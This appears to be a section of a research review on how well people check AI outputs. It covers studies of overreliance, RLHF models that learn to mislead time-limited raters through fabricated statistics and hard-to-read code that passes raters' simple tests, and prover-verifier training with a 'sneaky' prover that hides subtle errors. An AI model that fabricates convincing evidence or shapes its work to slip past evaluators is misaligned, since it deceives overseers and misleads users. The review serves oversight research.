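| Bonus per correct maze raised from 1 to 50 cents | Hard | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. Where the interval includes zero, the data don't establish an effect.

The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted, because solving them takes hardly any effort. It reduced overreliance on hard mazes. The researchers had also expected a reduction on medium mazes but didn't find a clear one, and they suggested that those mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much work.

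Written directions helped no more than having no explanation. They contain the same information as the highlighted path, but following them square by square is tedious. They did not make people more trusting either, which is some evidence against the idea that any explanation, read or unread, wins approval. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiment avoided cues that might build trust, while an output with a reassuring closing line includes one. The software called the AI's answers "suggestions", gave no accuracy figures and never described the AI as humanlike.

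In a small exploratory experiment, the highlighted path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Checking took almost no effort, so they no longer saved any by agreeing with the AI.

The bonus experiment varied the reward for checking. The AI was wrong on four of 16 mazes, so a perfect check was worth a quarter of a cent at the low bonus and 12.5 cents at the high one. People relied less on wrong answers when the bonus was high, but this fiftyfold increase had a smaller estimated effect than the highlighted path, which reduced overreliance by 2.47 on the model's scale in the same experiment. People who weighed the reward exactly against the effort would have checked almost nothing for a quarter of a cent. Some participants evidently checked for other reasons, and a few said they enjoyed the mazes.

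The last experiment measured how much money people would give up to save effort. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and a maze that also came with an explanation, for fewer credits. The offers changed until a participant valued the two options about equally. On medium mazes, people would give up about 19 credits (just under 2 cents) more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The sum is tiny, but it supports treating saved effort as a side transfer, because people will give up money to get it.

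The mazes leave out much of what makes real checking difficult. The stakes were low, and every explanation always exposed a wrong answer to anyone who followed it. In contrast, an AI's answer about a drug may cite a real page but misstate what it says. The simulated AI also made its errors on a fixed schedule, so it could not learn which explanations led people to accept its errors.

### Higher stakes without better judgment

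A later experiment supports the cost-benefit account with a different task. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes. For each one they could accept an AI's answer or work it out themselves. In the underlying model, a person accepts the AI's answer when

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

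Here $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\lambda$ is the cost of her effort, $\gamma$ is the reward for a right answer and $\beta$ is the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty and avoiding the effort is worth a penny to her, she accepts the AI's answer even when it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than her own.

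When Holstein and colleagues paid participants 6 pence for any right answer, participants accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the task themselves 50.5% of the time. This rate fell to 13.0% when the researchers halved the reward and offered a 3-pence bonus to people who worked out the right answer themselves. It was 19.9% when they offered a 6-pence bonus only where the AI's confidence was low.

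Accuracy barely changed. It was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Part of the reason is that many people chose to "solve" a photograph and then entered the AI's answer. They still earned the bonus if that answer was right, whether or not they had worked it out themselves. The rate of such matches was 45% with the general bonus, compared with 17% without one. Some of the matches will have been honest agreement, but participants also said openly that they entered the AI's answer for the money.

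Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, reports a result that fits the theory less well. In his experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures, with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. One group expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other expected up to £4.50, had to be more accurate to earn it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The second group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong answers.

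The checking condition predicts the extra time, since a larger penalty makes a check more worthwhile, but it doesn't predict that the check will work. If looking at an image for longer hardly improves the odds of finding an error, the detection rate stays low and higher stakes make little difference. But this would leave overreliance unchanged, and it rose. Johnson suggested that people who could not confirm their own judgment may have deferred to the AI under pressure. The sample was small and the effect modest, so this finding is a reason for caution about the bonus result from the mazes but does not refute it.

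Other errors have little to do with saving effort. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. These stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 per six questions and raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. But still only 8% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 41% among people who faced the same stakes without AI.

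At those payoffs, answering makes sense only for someone who is right more than half the time. People with access to the AI were right about one time in six, so they lost money by answering when "I don't know" would have cost them nothing. In a related experiment, their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100 with stakes and 75.9 without. This counts as deception under the worked model's test, because they expected to gain from a choice that made them worse off. Paying raters more for accuracy can change how much effort they make, but they may still misjudge when that effort is needed.

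The experiments support a loose version of the checking condition. People check more when checking is easier and usually when the reward for it is larger, although habit and misplaced confidence also affect what they do. These findings are about how raters behave, not what models learn. In the permission study, the vendor put the dangerous command on the screen, and about 86% of testers approved it even though nobody had trained Claude to get testers to approve it. A policy trained on approvals like these would get almost no signal to avoid such commands, whether or not it learned to make checking look unnecessary.

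## Time-limited raters who were misled without working less

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch. In about 150 hours of human evaluation, people judged models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers also recorded how hard the raters worked, which helps to distinguish raters who check less from raters who check as much as before but find less. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and critics have since found serious faults in the training.

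### A long passage in three minutes

In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. It had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy picked an answer and argued for it. The rater saw all of this and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes.

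In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. The rater had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could write test cases and run it on them. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's own tests, about 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues recruited 35 readers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, but after a trial round they dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, worked carelessly or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts. Raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and none saw the same question twice.

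A right verdict on a passage earned 3 dollars and a wrong one 1.50. Even a reader who was always wrong would make 30 dollars per hour of judging, more than twice what some of Bard's raters earned. For programs, a verdict given with full confidence earned 9 dollars if it was right and 1 dollar if it was wrong. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned 4 or 2 dollars, and an unsure one earned 2. Raters could therefore earn more by overstating their confidence. A rater who thought her chances were even would average 5 dollars by claiming certainty but only 3 by claiming 75% confidence. For this reason, Wen and colleagues warned against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. They counted an output as approved if the rater thought it more likely right than wrong.

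### Automatic rewards in place of raters

Wen and colleagues used these raters' verdicts only to measure the effect of training. The training itself used three automatic rewards. Two of these were reward models, and the researchers used each to train a separate policy on the reading questions. The first was specific to that task and was fitted to people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier study that set no time limit. The second was a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

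The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people check code. The raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore gave the policy full reward for any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, defined as the two that the most programs from the untrained policy passed.

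This rule imitated raters fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts. But under this rule, a program that passed two easy tests and failed the other 32 scored as high as a perfect one.

### More approval without more right answers

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval, before and after |
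|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness hardly changed. With the general reward model, correctness went from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters judged outputs correctly less than half the time.

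Most raters contributed to the increase. In the reading task, 71% made more errors after the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, and 76% did after it was trained with the general one. Among the programmers, 90% made more errors, though there were only ten of them and that result was barely statistically significant.

The changes in approval and error rates suggest that the raters didn't simply become more lenient, which would have led them to approve more of the right outputs too. If correctness stayed the same, raters approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 outputs but hardly any more right ones. After training with the task-specific reward model, they approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and rejected about five more right ones. With the general model, they approved about eight more wrong answers and one more right one.

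### The same effort, with worse results

Readers used the full three minutes before and after training. Programmers' error rate rose even though they spent 558 seconds on an output from the trained policy, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

A lower detection rate explains this better than saved effort does. If the raters checked every output and approved it unless they found an error, their detection rate fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward model, from 53% to 30% with the general one, and from 70% to 52% on programs.

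The raters worked about as long as before, and those who judged the policy trained with the task-specific model made 15.6 more errors per 100 verdicts. At 1.50 dollars per error, that cost them about 23 cents a verdict. The extra approvals therefore came from deceiving the raters without giving them anything in return, so a rise in false approval doesn't by itself show that raters gave approval in exchange for saved effort.

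The time limit makes the effort data less informative than they look. Suppose a rater needs three minutes to refute a clumsy wrong argument and eight to refute a polished one. With a three-minute limit, she spends the same time on both but catches only the clumsy one, so the extra time needed for checking shows up only as a lower detection rate. Without the limit, she might have worked for eight minutes, or decided that the check was no longer worth the effort and approved the answer at once. We can't tell which from the reading data. The programmers had a little more time to spare, but they too used more than 90% of their ten minutes on average after training.

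The data rule out the simplest kind of saving, in which a reassuring output lets raters finish early. Raters presumably had a reason to finish early, since they were paid per verdict. But they could have spent the three minutes searching the passage, rereading the argument or just waiting, so the number of tests is better evidence of checking than the time spent. That number went up.

Wen and colleagues dropped raters who agreed blindly or worked carelessly, the people most likely to approve an output to save effort. Those who remained were paid well to be right and knew that the researchers were scoring them. Their steady effort shows that false approval can rise among conscientious raters. It doesn't show how ordinary raters, with less to gain from a right verdict, would respond to the same outputs.

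### Invented evidence and unreadable code

The policy made up evidence before training too, but raters often found it irrelevant or nonsensical, and the evidence it made up after training was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the policy supported a wrong answer with figures for the billions that open access would add to national economies. Wen and colleagues identified the figures as fabricated, but a rater agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". A person reading at ordinary speed gets through at most a fifth of the passage in three minutes, so she can't conclude that evidence is invented just because she hasn't seen it.

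Real quotations could mislead raters as well. One question was whether the rulers of Earth in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens. The trained policy gave the wrong answer, aliens, and backed it with selected lines from the story. A rater who looked up those lines would only have confirmed that they were in the story. To see the mistake, the rater had to find other parts of the story that contradicted them.

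Training also removed a useful warning sign. Before training, the policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so a rater could spot a problem without opening the passage. After training, it argued more consistently for the wrong answer, and any fallacies in its reasoning were usually subtler.

After training, the policy's programs were harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces into which programmers usually divide code. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests, and training had rewarded the policy for passing simple tests. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test a rater wrote before training, but afterward they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the program from after training passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the dataset's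 tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

The programmers' total effort therefore doesn't show that they changed how they checked the code. Reading it became harder, so they did more testing, which was less likely to expose the remaining errors. The worked model doesn't represent this shift because it has only one kind of check. If an output makes the best check harder, a rater may spend just as long on a worse one.

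Programmers rating the code also lost an easy way to recognise a bad program. They often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs. In a problem about a cinema queue, the earlier program looked back at the previous two customers even when there weren't any, and raters noticed this quickly. The later program avoided such obvious faults, which is a real improvement, but it was still wrong.

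### A reward model without the passage

The main critique concerns how the policies came to write such outputs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage during training. Each received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so it couldn't check the argument against the passage. The policy did receive a passage, but the code cut it so short that in about 86–88% of cases it no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

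A policy in this position can't learn to answer correctly, because it lacks the facts and its reward doesn't depend on them. It can still learn which arguments the reward model scores higher, even if the difference is small. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when two outputs tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small bonus can make one of them strictly better.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for much of the gain. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall here, even without the passage, so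 the earlier decline also depended on the older model or the original prompts.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because people with little time can't check long articles either. That is true of some raters, but it doesn't fit the experiment well. Their raters had the passage and three minutes to search it, while a reward model without the passage can't check at all. The judgments behind the task-specific reward model came from people who had no time limit. They hadn't seen the whole passage either, but they had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. A list of training inputs in the paper's appendix omits the passage, but in the paper Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice and didn't discuss the omission.

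Wen and colleagues had also trained policies on true correctness and asked people to judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false approval rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. Both groups' results suggest that the faulty reward was the cause, but the groups disagree about how closely that reward resembles the ones developers use.

The programming result has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged denser programs, which would partly explain why they became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming policy with these faults corrected, so how much the faults affected the result is unknown.

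The human study wasn't repeated for either task, so nobody knows whether raters would have approved more wrong answers from the corrected policy. If they had approved the same share of wrong answers as in the original study (46.7% before training and 70.2% after), they would have approved fewer in total, because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The number of approved wrong answers would have fallen from about 24 per 100 outputs to about 20.

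The human results still show that some outputs can mislead raters who check carefully under a time limit, without saving them any work. The results are much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs, especially in the reading task. Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk plausible but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

### Fabrication with the evidence at hand

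A later experiment removes one of the faults. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to argue for the prosecution in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. They gave each model a list of the evidence and rewarded it almost entirely for how much it raised another AI model's estimate of the chance of conviction. When that estimate started at only 10%, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps.

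A lack of information can't explain these inventions. But the reward was also unusual, because it favoured persuading the juror to convict whatever the facts. When approval comes from a rater who catches some errors, being right has at least some advantage. The inventions also became more obvious with training, in that any given version of the model recognised later inventions more easily than earlier ones. The polished fabrications in Wen and colleagues' reading task seem to have become less obvious with training, at least to human raters.

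*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports higher ratings alongside worse language. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, but in a marketplace test the policy made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading. The language results measure what the policy wrote, so they don't show how many errors the evaluators missed or how hard they looked for them.

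Arguments from an AI can also sway people when the AI hasn't been trained to win approval. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged an AI's answers to science and maths problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about five points, which could be chance with 25 people per group. Showing people arguments both for and against the answer seemed to work better, since they then accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers than with no explanation.

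Models can also be trained to write explanations that improve people's judgment, much as they can be trained to write maths solutions that are easy to check. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants used an AI's explanations to help them tell AI-written texts from human ones. They were right 63.8% of the time when the explainer had been trained with a simulator of real people's decisions, and 55.2% of the time when the simulator had learned from an AI model's decisions instead. Given explanations from before this training, that AI model was right 76.4% of the time while people did little better than chance, so its decisions were a poor guide to which explanations people needed.

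## Maths solutions trained to be easy to check

The clearest attempt to train a model to write solutions that are genuinely easy to check used grade-school word problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family for right answers alone. A program compared the final answer with an answer key and ignored the working. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

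Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, without scratch paper or a calculator. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably. With the trained model's solutions, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful. The reward did not take raters into account, so the solutions became harder to check as a by-product of training for something else.

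### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues needed a reward for being easy to check. They used a much smaller model as a stand-in for people, on the theory that a solution a weak model can check should also be easy for a person in a hurry to check. They call the policy, which writes the solutions, the prover, and the small model the verifier. The verifier acts as the reward model by scoring how convincing the solutions are. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training took about a thousandth of the computing power that the prover's did.

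Training ran in rounds of four steps:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the answer key in place of raters' preferences.
2. The prover receives a problem and an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky, with equal odds. The sneaky instruction asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, in working that is otherwise coherent.
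3. The verifier scores the solutions. The helpful prover earns rewards for convincing right solutions, and the sneaky prover for convincing wrong ones.
4. The researchers add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data. Both models then start the next round from their original weights, so only the data carry over.

The fourth step makes the verifier harder to fool. If a trick works in one round, the wrong solutions that use it go into the verifier's next training set, and the sneaky prover has to find another trick.

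In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. That arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to see that Aliya's age should have been multiplied by three.

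The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, more convincing than average | Plus the score's lead over the average | Minus the lead |
| Wrong, more convincing than average | Minus the lead | Plus the lead |
| Right or wrong, no more convincing than average | −1 | −1 |

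This reward sometimes puts convincingness ahead of correctness. A helpful prover loses 1 for a correct solution that scores below average, but only 0.3 for an incorrect one that scores 0.3 above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked worse. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small model could tell them apart, and the verifier had probably learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

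### Completeness and soundness

The game is designed to achieve two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution to problem $x$, and let $v$ be the verifier's score, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right).

Completeness means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier fully accepts those solutions, so $v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$ for all $x$. Soundness means that the verifier gives no credit to a wrong solution from any prover $\pi'$ of the same kind, so $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ whenever $\pi'(x)$ is wrong.

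A verifier should accept every right solution and be sound, meaning that it accepts no wrong ones. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier could accept every right solution by accepting everything, or be sound but useless by rejecting everything. Kirchner and colleagues studied an idealised version of their game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the prover then gives its best response. They proved that this version reaches equilibrium exactly when the verifier has both properties.

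Real models only approximate this, so the researchers tested soundness by training new provers to attack the verifier. After the first round, none of the three kinds of attack beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, at least within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read.

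People aren't perfectly sound verifiers either, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who misjudges a check even when told which one to make.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a variant that rewarded the prover only for being convincing. They assigned it no role, and its reward was the verifier's score, whether the solution was right or wrong. This is close to ordinary training with a reward model, except that the verifier learned from the prover's latest solutions after every round. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds, which suggests that the verifier was becoming more robust.

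### Results with contractors

In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments on an even mix of right and wrong solutions. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, they judged them as accurately as they had judged the starting model's solutions, although the prover solved many more problems than the starting model.

The two measures leave some doubt about what improved. Accuracy on a mix of right and wrong solutions can rise because people approve more of the right ones, even if they catch no more errors. The time measure covers only correct verdicts, so it leaves out people who quickly approved a wrong solution.

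OpenAI paid the contractors for finishing the task and didn't tell them whether their verdicts were right. According to the worked model, they had almost no reason to check the solutions. Most evidently checked anyway, but the researchers excluded four whose verdicts were no better than chance.

The human results for sneaky solutions come from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors judged a fairly high share of these solutions correctly, but the share fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues disclose a design flaw that may have affected the verdicts through practice or fatigue, which is that the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice should have made the contractors better. Some evidence suggests that the errors did become subtler. When GPT-4 marked the solutions piece by piece, the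 average piece scored higher in later rounds while the worst piece still scored very low, so the flaws had become more isolated.

The same pilot is the only test with people of the variant that rewarded convincingness alone. The contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. This is weak evidence that the variant has no effect, because the pilot had so few people and the same design flaw, but it gives no reason to think that a better verifier is enough to make solutions easier for people to check.

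In the worked model, a policy trained on approval alone would leave out a link that helped the rater catch errors. The helpful prover in the prover-verifier game, by contrast, gains nothing from hiding its errors, because its reward uses an answer key to penalise convincing wrong solutions, which approval alone would reward. This method needs an answer key for its training problems, but for much of what raters judge, such as medical advice or summaries, a key is expensive or doesn't exist.

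### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover achieved half of the other model's gain in accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Together, these figures would mean that both models started at about 40%. The reward may be partly responsible for the loss, since it sometimes penalized a plain right solution more than a persuasive wrong one.

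Another possible cause is that the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving these jobs to separate models, and Kim and Lee did so with much smaller models. Their solver was trained only to get the right answer, and it reached 57.0% on a set of grade-school problems. A second model, the translator, then rewrote the solutions for the verifier. It almost always kept the solver's answer, so accuracy was still 56.9%. Their reproduction of the original method reached only 22.3%, but Kim and Lee note that this model had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof, which may also explain the gap.

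The translations weren't tested on people. A faithful translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, and here the solver got 43 of every 100 answers wrong. A rater would benefit only if the translation left those mistakes easy to find.

### Planting errors to test for genuine ease

The contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' study saw different errors in solutions from different models. If a model's errors become harder to catch, the cause may be the errors themselves or how the model presents its work. To separate these causes, a developer can plant known errors in correct outputs, show raters the same flawed outputs in two formats, and measure how long raters take and how many of the errors they catch.

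The new format is easier to check if raters take less time and still catch as many planted errors. If they take less time but catch fewer, the format only seems easier, because they have saved time by checking less or less well. Raters may also catch fewer errors without saving any time, as Wen and colleagues' programmers did. The test also needs some correct outputs, because a rater who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

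Suppose raters have to judge 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and earn $14 an hour. A test with planted errors has provided the times and detection rates in this invented example:

| Format | Seconds per output | Errors caught | Wages for 1,000 outputs | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80% | $233 | 20 |
| Genuinely easier | 40 | 80% | $156 | 20 |
| Apparently easier | 40 | 55% | $156 | 45 |

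Both new formats save $78 in wages. With the one that seems easier to check, raters also approve 25 more wrong outputs, so the saving is worthwhile only if each false approval costs the developer less than about $3. The worked model assumes a cost of $20, so the developer would lose $500 to save $78.

A test with too few judgments can also miss a real fall in detection. With 100 judgments of planted errors per format, a fall from 80% to 70% could still be chance. Measuring the difference to within five percentage points either way takes about 500 judgments per format. The time limit should also be generous, so that the test can record any extra time raters need when solutions are harder to check.

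*HoT* (2025) reports an experiment close to this test. The AI's answers highlighted the facts they used from the question, and 63 students judged answers with or without the highlights. The errors were the models' own, not planted, but the researchers used the same answers in both formats. With highlights, the average time fell from 62 to 47 seconds. Students judged right answers correctly more often (84% compared with 79%), but caught only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72% without highlights. By the standard of the planted-error test, the highlighted answers only seemed easier to check.

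Some obvious summary figures would hide the problem. At those speeds, a student who judged only wrong answers would catch about 42 an hour in either format. *HoT* points out that AI answers are right more often than not, so highlights should still improve people's overall accuracy. If 90% of answers are right, highlights raise overall accuracy from about 78% to 82%. But approving everything unread would be 90% accurate, and with highlights, false approvals rise from 2.8 to 4.5 per 100 answers.

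A diagram did better than highlights in a study with planted errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students solutions to maths problems in one of four formats, with no time limit per question. Students who saw the solution as an interactive diagram of linked quantities identified the faulty step 85% of the time, compared with 66% for plain text. They took 58 seconds on average instead of 65, though that difference could be due to chance. The diagram at least meets the test, since students found more errors with no sign of extra effort.

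The study's other main measure, whether students correctly judged a solution right or wrong, is less informative. It rose from 73.5% with plain text to 85.6% with the diagram, but nine in ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%. Identifying the faulty step is better evidence because students can't do it just by rejecting every solution.

Asking raters which format they prefer can't replace testing whether they find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for planted errors in solutions written in six formats. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out. People found the faulty step in 57% of its flawed solutions and wrongly reported errors in 19% of its correct ones. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which was slightly less popular,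 the figures were 95% and 8%. These percentages rest on few judgments because each person judged each format only once for errors. Still, a reward model trained on such preferences would score the plan format higher.

The result also depends on which errors the developer plants. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and AI models had the most trouble with omissions, where the reasoning leaves out a necessary premise. A test that planted only wrong sums would miss this weakness. Planted errors may be easier to catch than those left after training on approval, because such training favours errors that raters overlook. The developer could use a sneaky prover to supply errors that are harder to catch.

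More accurate models don't seem to be easier to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, followed two open models through their training and had AI raters judge the answers with and without the working. The raters accepted some wrong answers when they saw no working. For one model on grade-school problems, they caught 71.7% of these once they read the working. After the next stage, which trained the model directly on preference data, they caught only 60.2%. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to be among the hardest to check.

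Part of this may be due to which errors remain. As a model improves, it gets the easy problems right, and its mistakes on hard problems may be difficult to spot however it explains them. Planting the same errors in solutions from each stage would show how much is due to the explanations. Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting the working. Changing only its style didn't help raters, but comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out the inconsistencies did, which gave raters information the original lacked.

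### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a program can do most of the checking. A person or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program confirms that each step follows by fixed rules. Unlike an AI grader, the program can't be swayed by persuasive wording. It finds essentially every invalid step, and checking takes a person almost no time. By comparison, undergraduates took about 90 hours to check 864 proofs in ordinary language for *ProofVerifier* (2026), or just over six minutes per proof.

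People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, because a program can only confirm that the proof establishes the statement. If someone formalising a claim about whole numbers mistakenly assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion about that number follows, because no such number exists. The program will then correctly accept a worthless proof. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so reading it takes less effort, but the reader has to understand both the mathematics and the formal language.

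The same difficulty affects systems that translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks people's written proofs using Lean. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from its user studies, along with the Lean code the system generated. They found 56 of the proofs fully correct, but the system marked 11 of those as containing an error and another four as incomplete. It passed very few flawed proofs as correct. Such wrong verdicts can occur even when Lean checks the code correctly, because the code may misstate the proof.

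The planted-error test also works for formal statements. A developer could change one condition in a statement, supply a valid proof of the altered version, and count how many readers notice that the statement is no longer the theorem they asked for.

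## Citations that readers rarely open

When an answer cites a source for a drug dose, a rater who opens the page and finds the dose there can check the answer faster. A rater who doesn't open it may still take the citation as a sign that somebody looked the dose up. The citation then makes her trust the answer more without helping her find an error.

A citation can lower the cost of checking and raise the rater's belief in the output's accuracy at the same time. In the plain case of the worked model, where a check costs 1 dollar and the expected penalty is 6 dollars, a bare link to a long document might lower the cost of a check to 80 cents. The rater would then check as long as she believed the accuracy was below about 87%. If the link also raises her belief to 90%, she stops checking, even though checking has become cheaper. An exact quotation with a page number might lower the cost to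 25 cents, and she would then still check at a belief of 90%.

### How often people look

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and recorded how often the students pointed the mouse at a reference or clicked on it. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. The students skipped most references even though their task was to judge accuracy, and they still gave most systems average satisfaction ratings above four out of five. The sample is tiny, and the systems date from mid-2025.

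Peer reviewers, the researchers who judge papers before publication, have more training in checking sources. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about how they handle references. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they did not thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The first figure represents only 23 people, so with sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. People also tend to overstate their diligence, so it may be higher. Academic reviewers have a whole paper to assess, and 91.5% of the survey's respondents held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations.

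Peer reviewers' trust in references may be reasonable. Xu and colleagues also searched for the references in 56,381 published conference papers and found that 1.07% of the papers, or about one in 93, had at least one invalid reference. But when the researchers asked 13 AI models for references, the models made up between 14% and 95% of them. A rater who trusted references in AI outputs the way reviewers trust those in papers could therefore miss far more invalid ones. A reference that exists may also fail to support the claim it is cited for.

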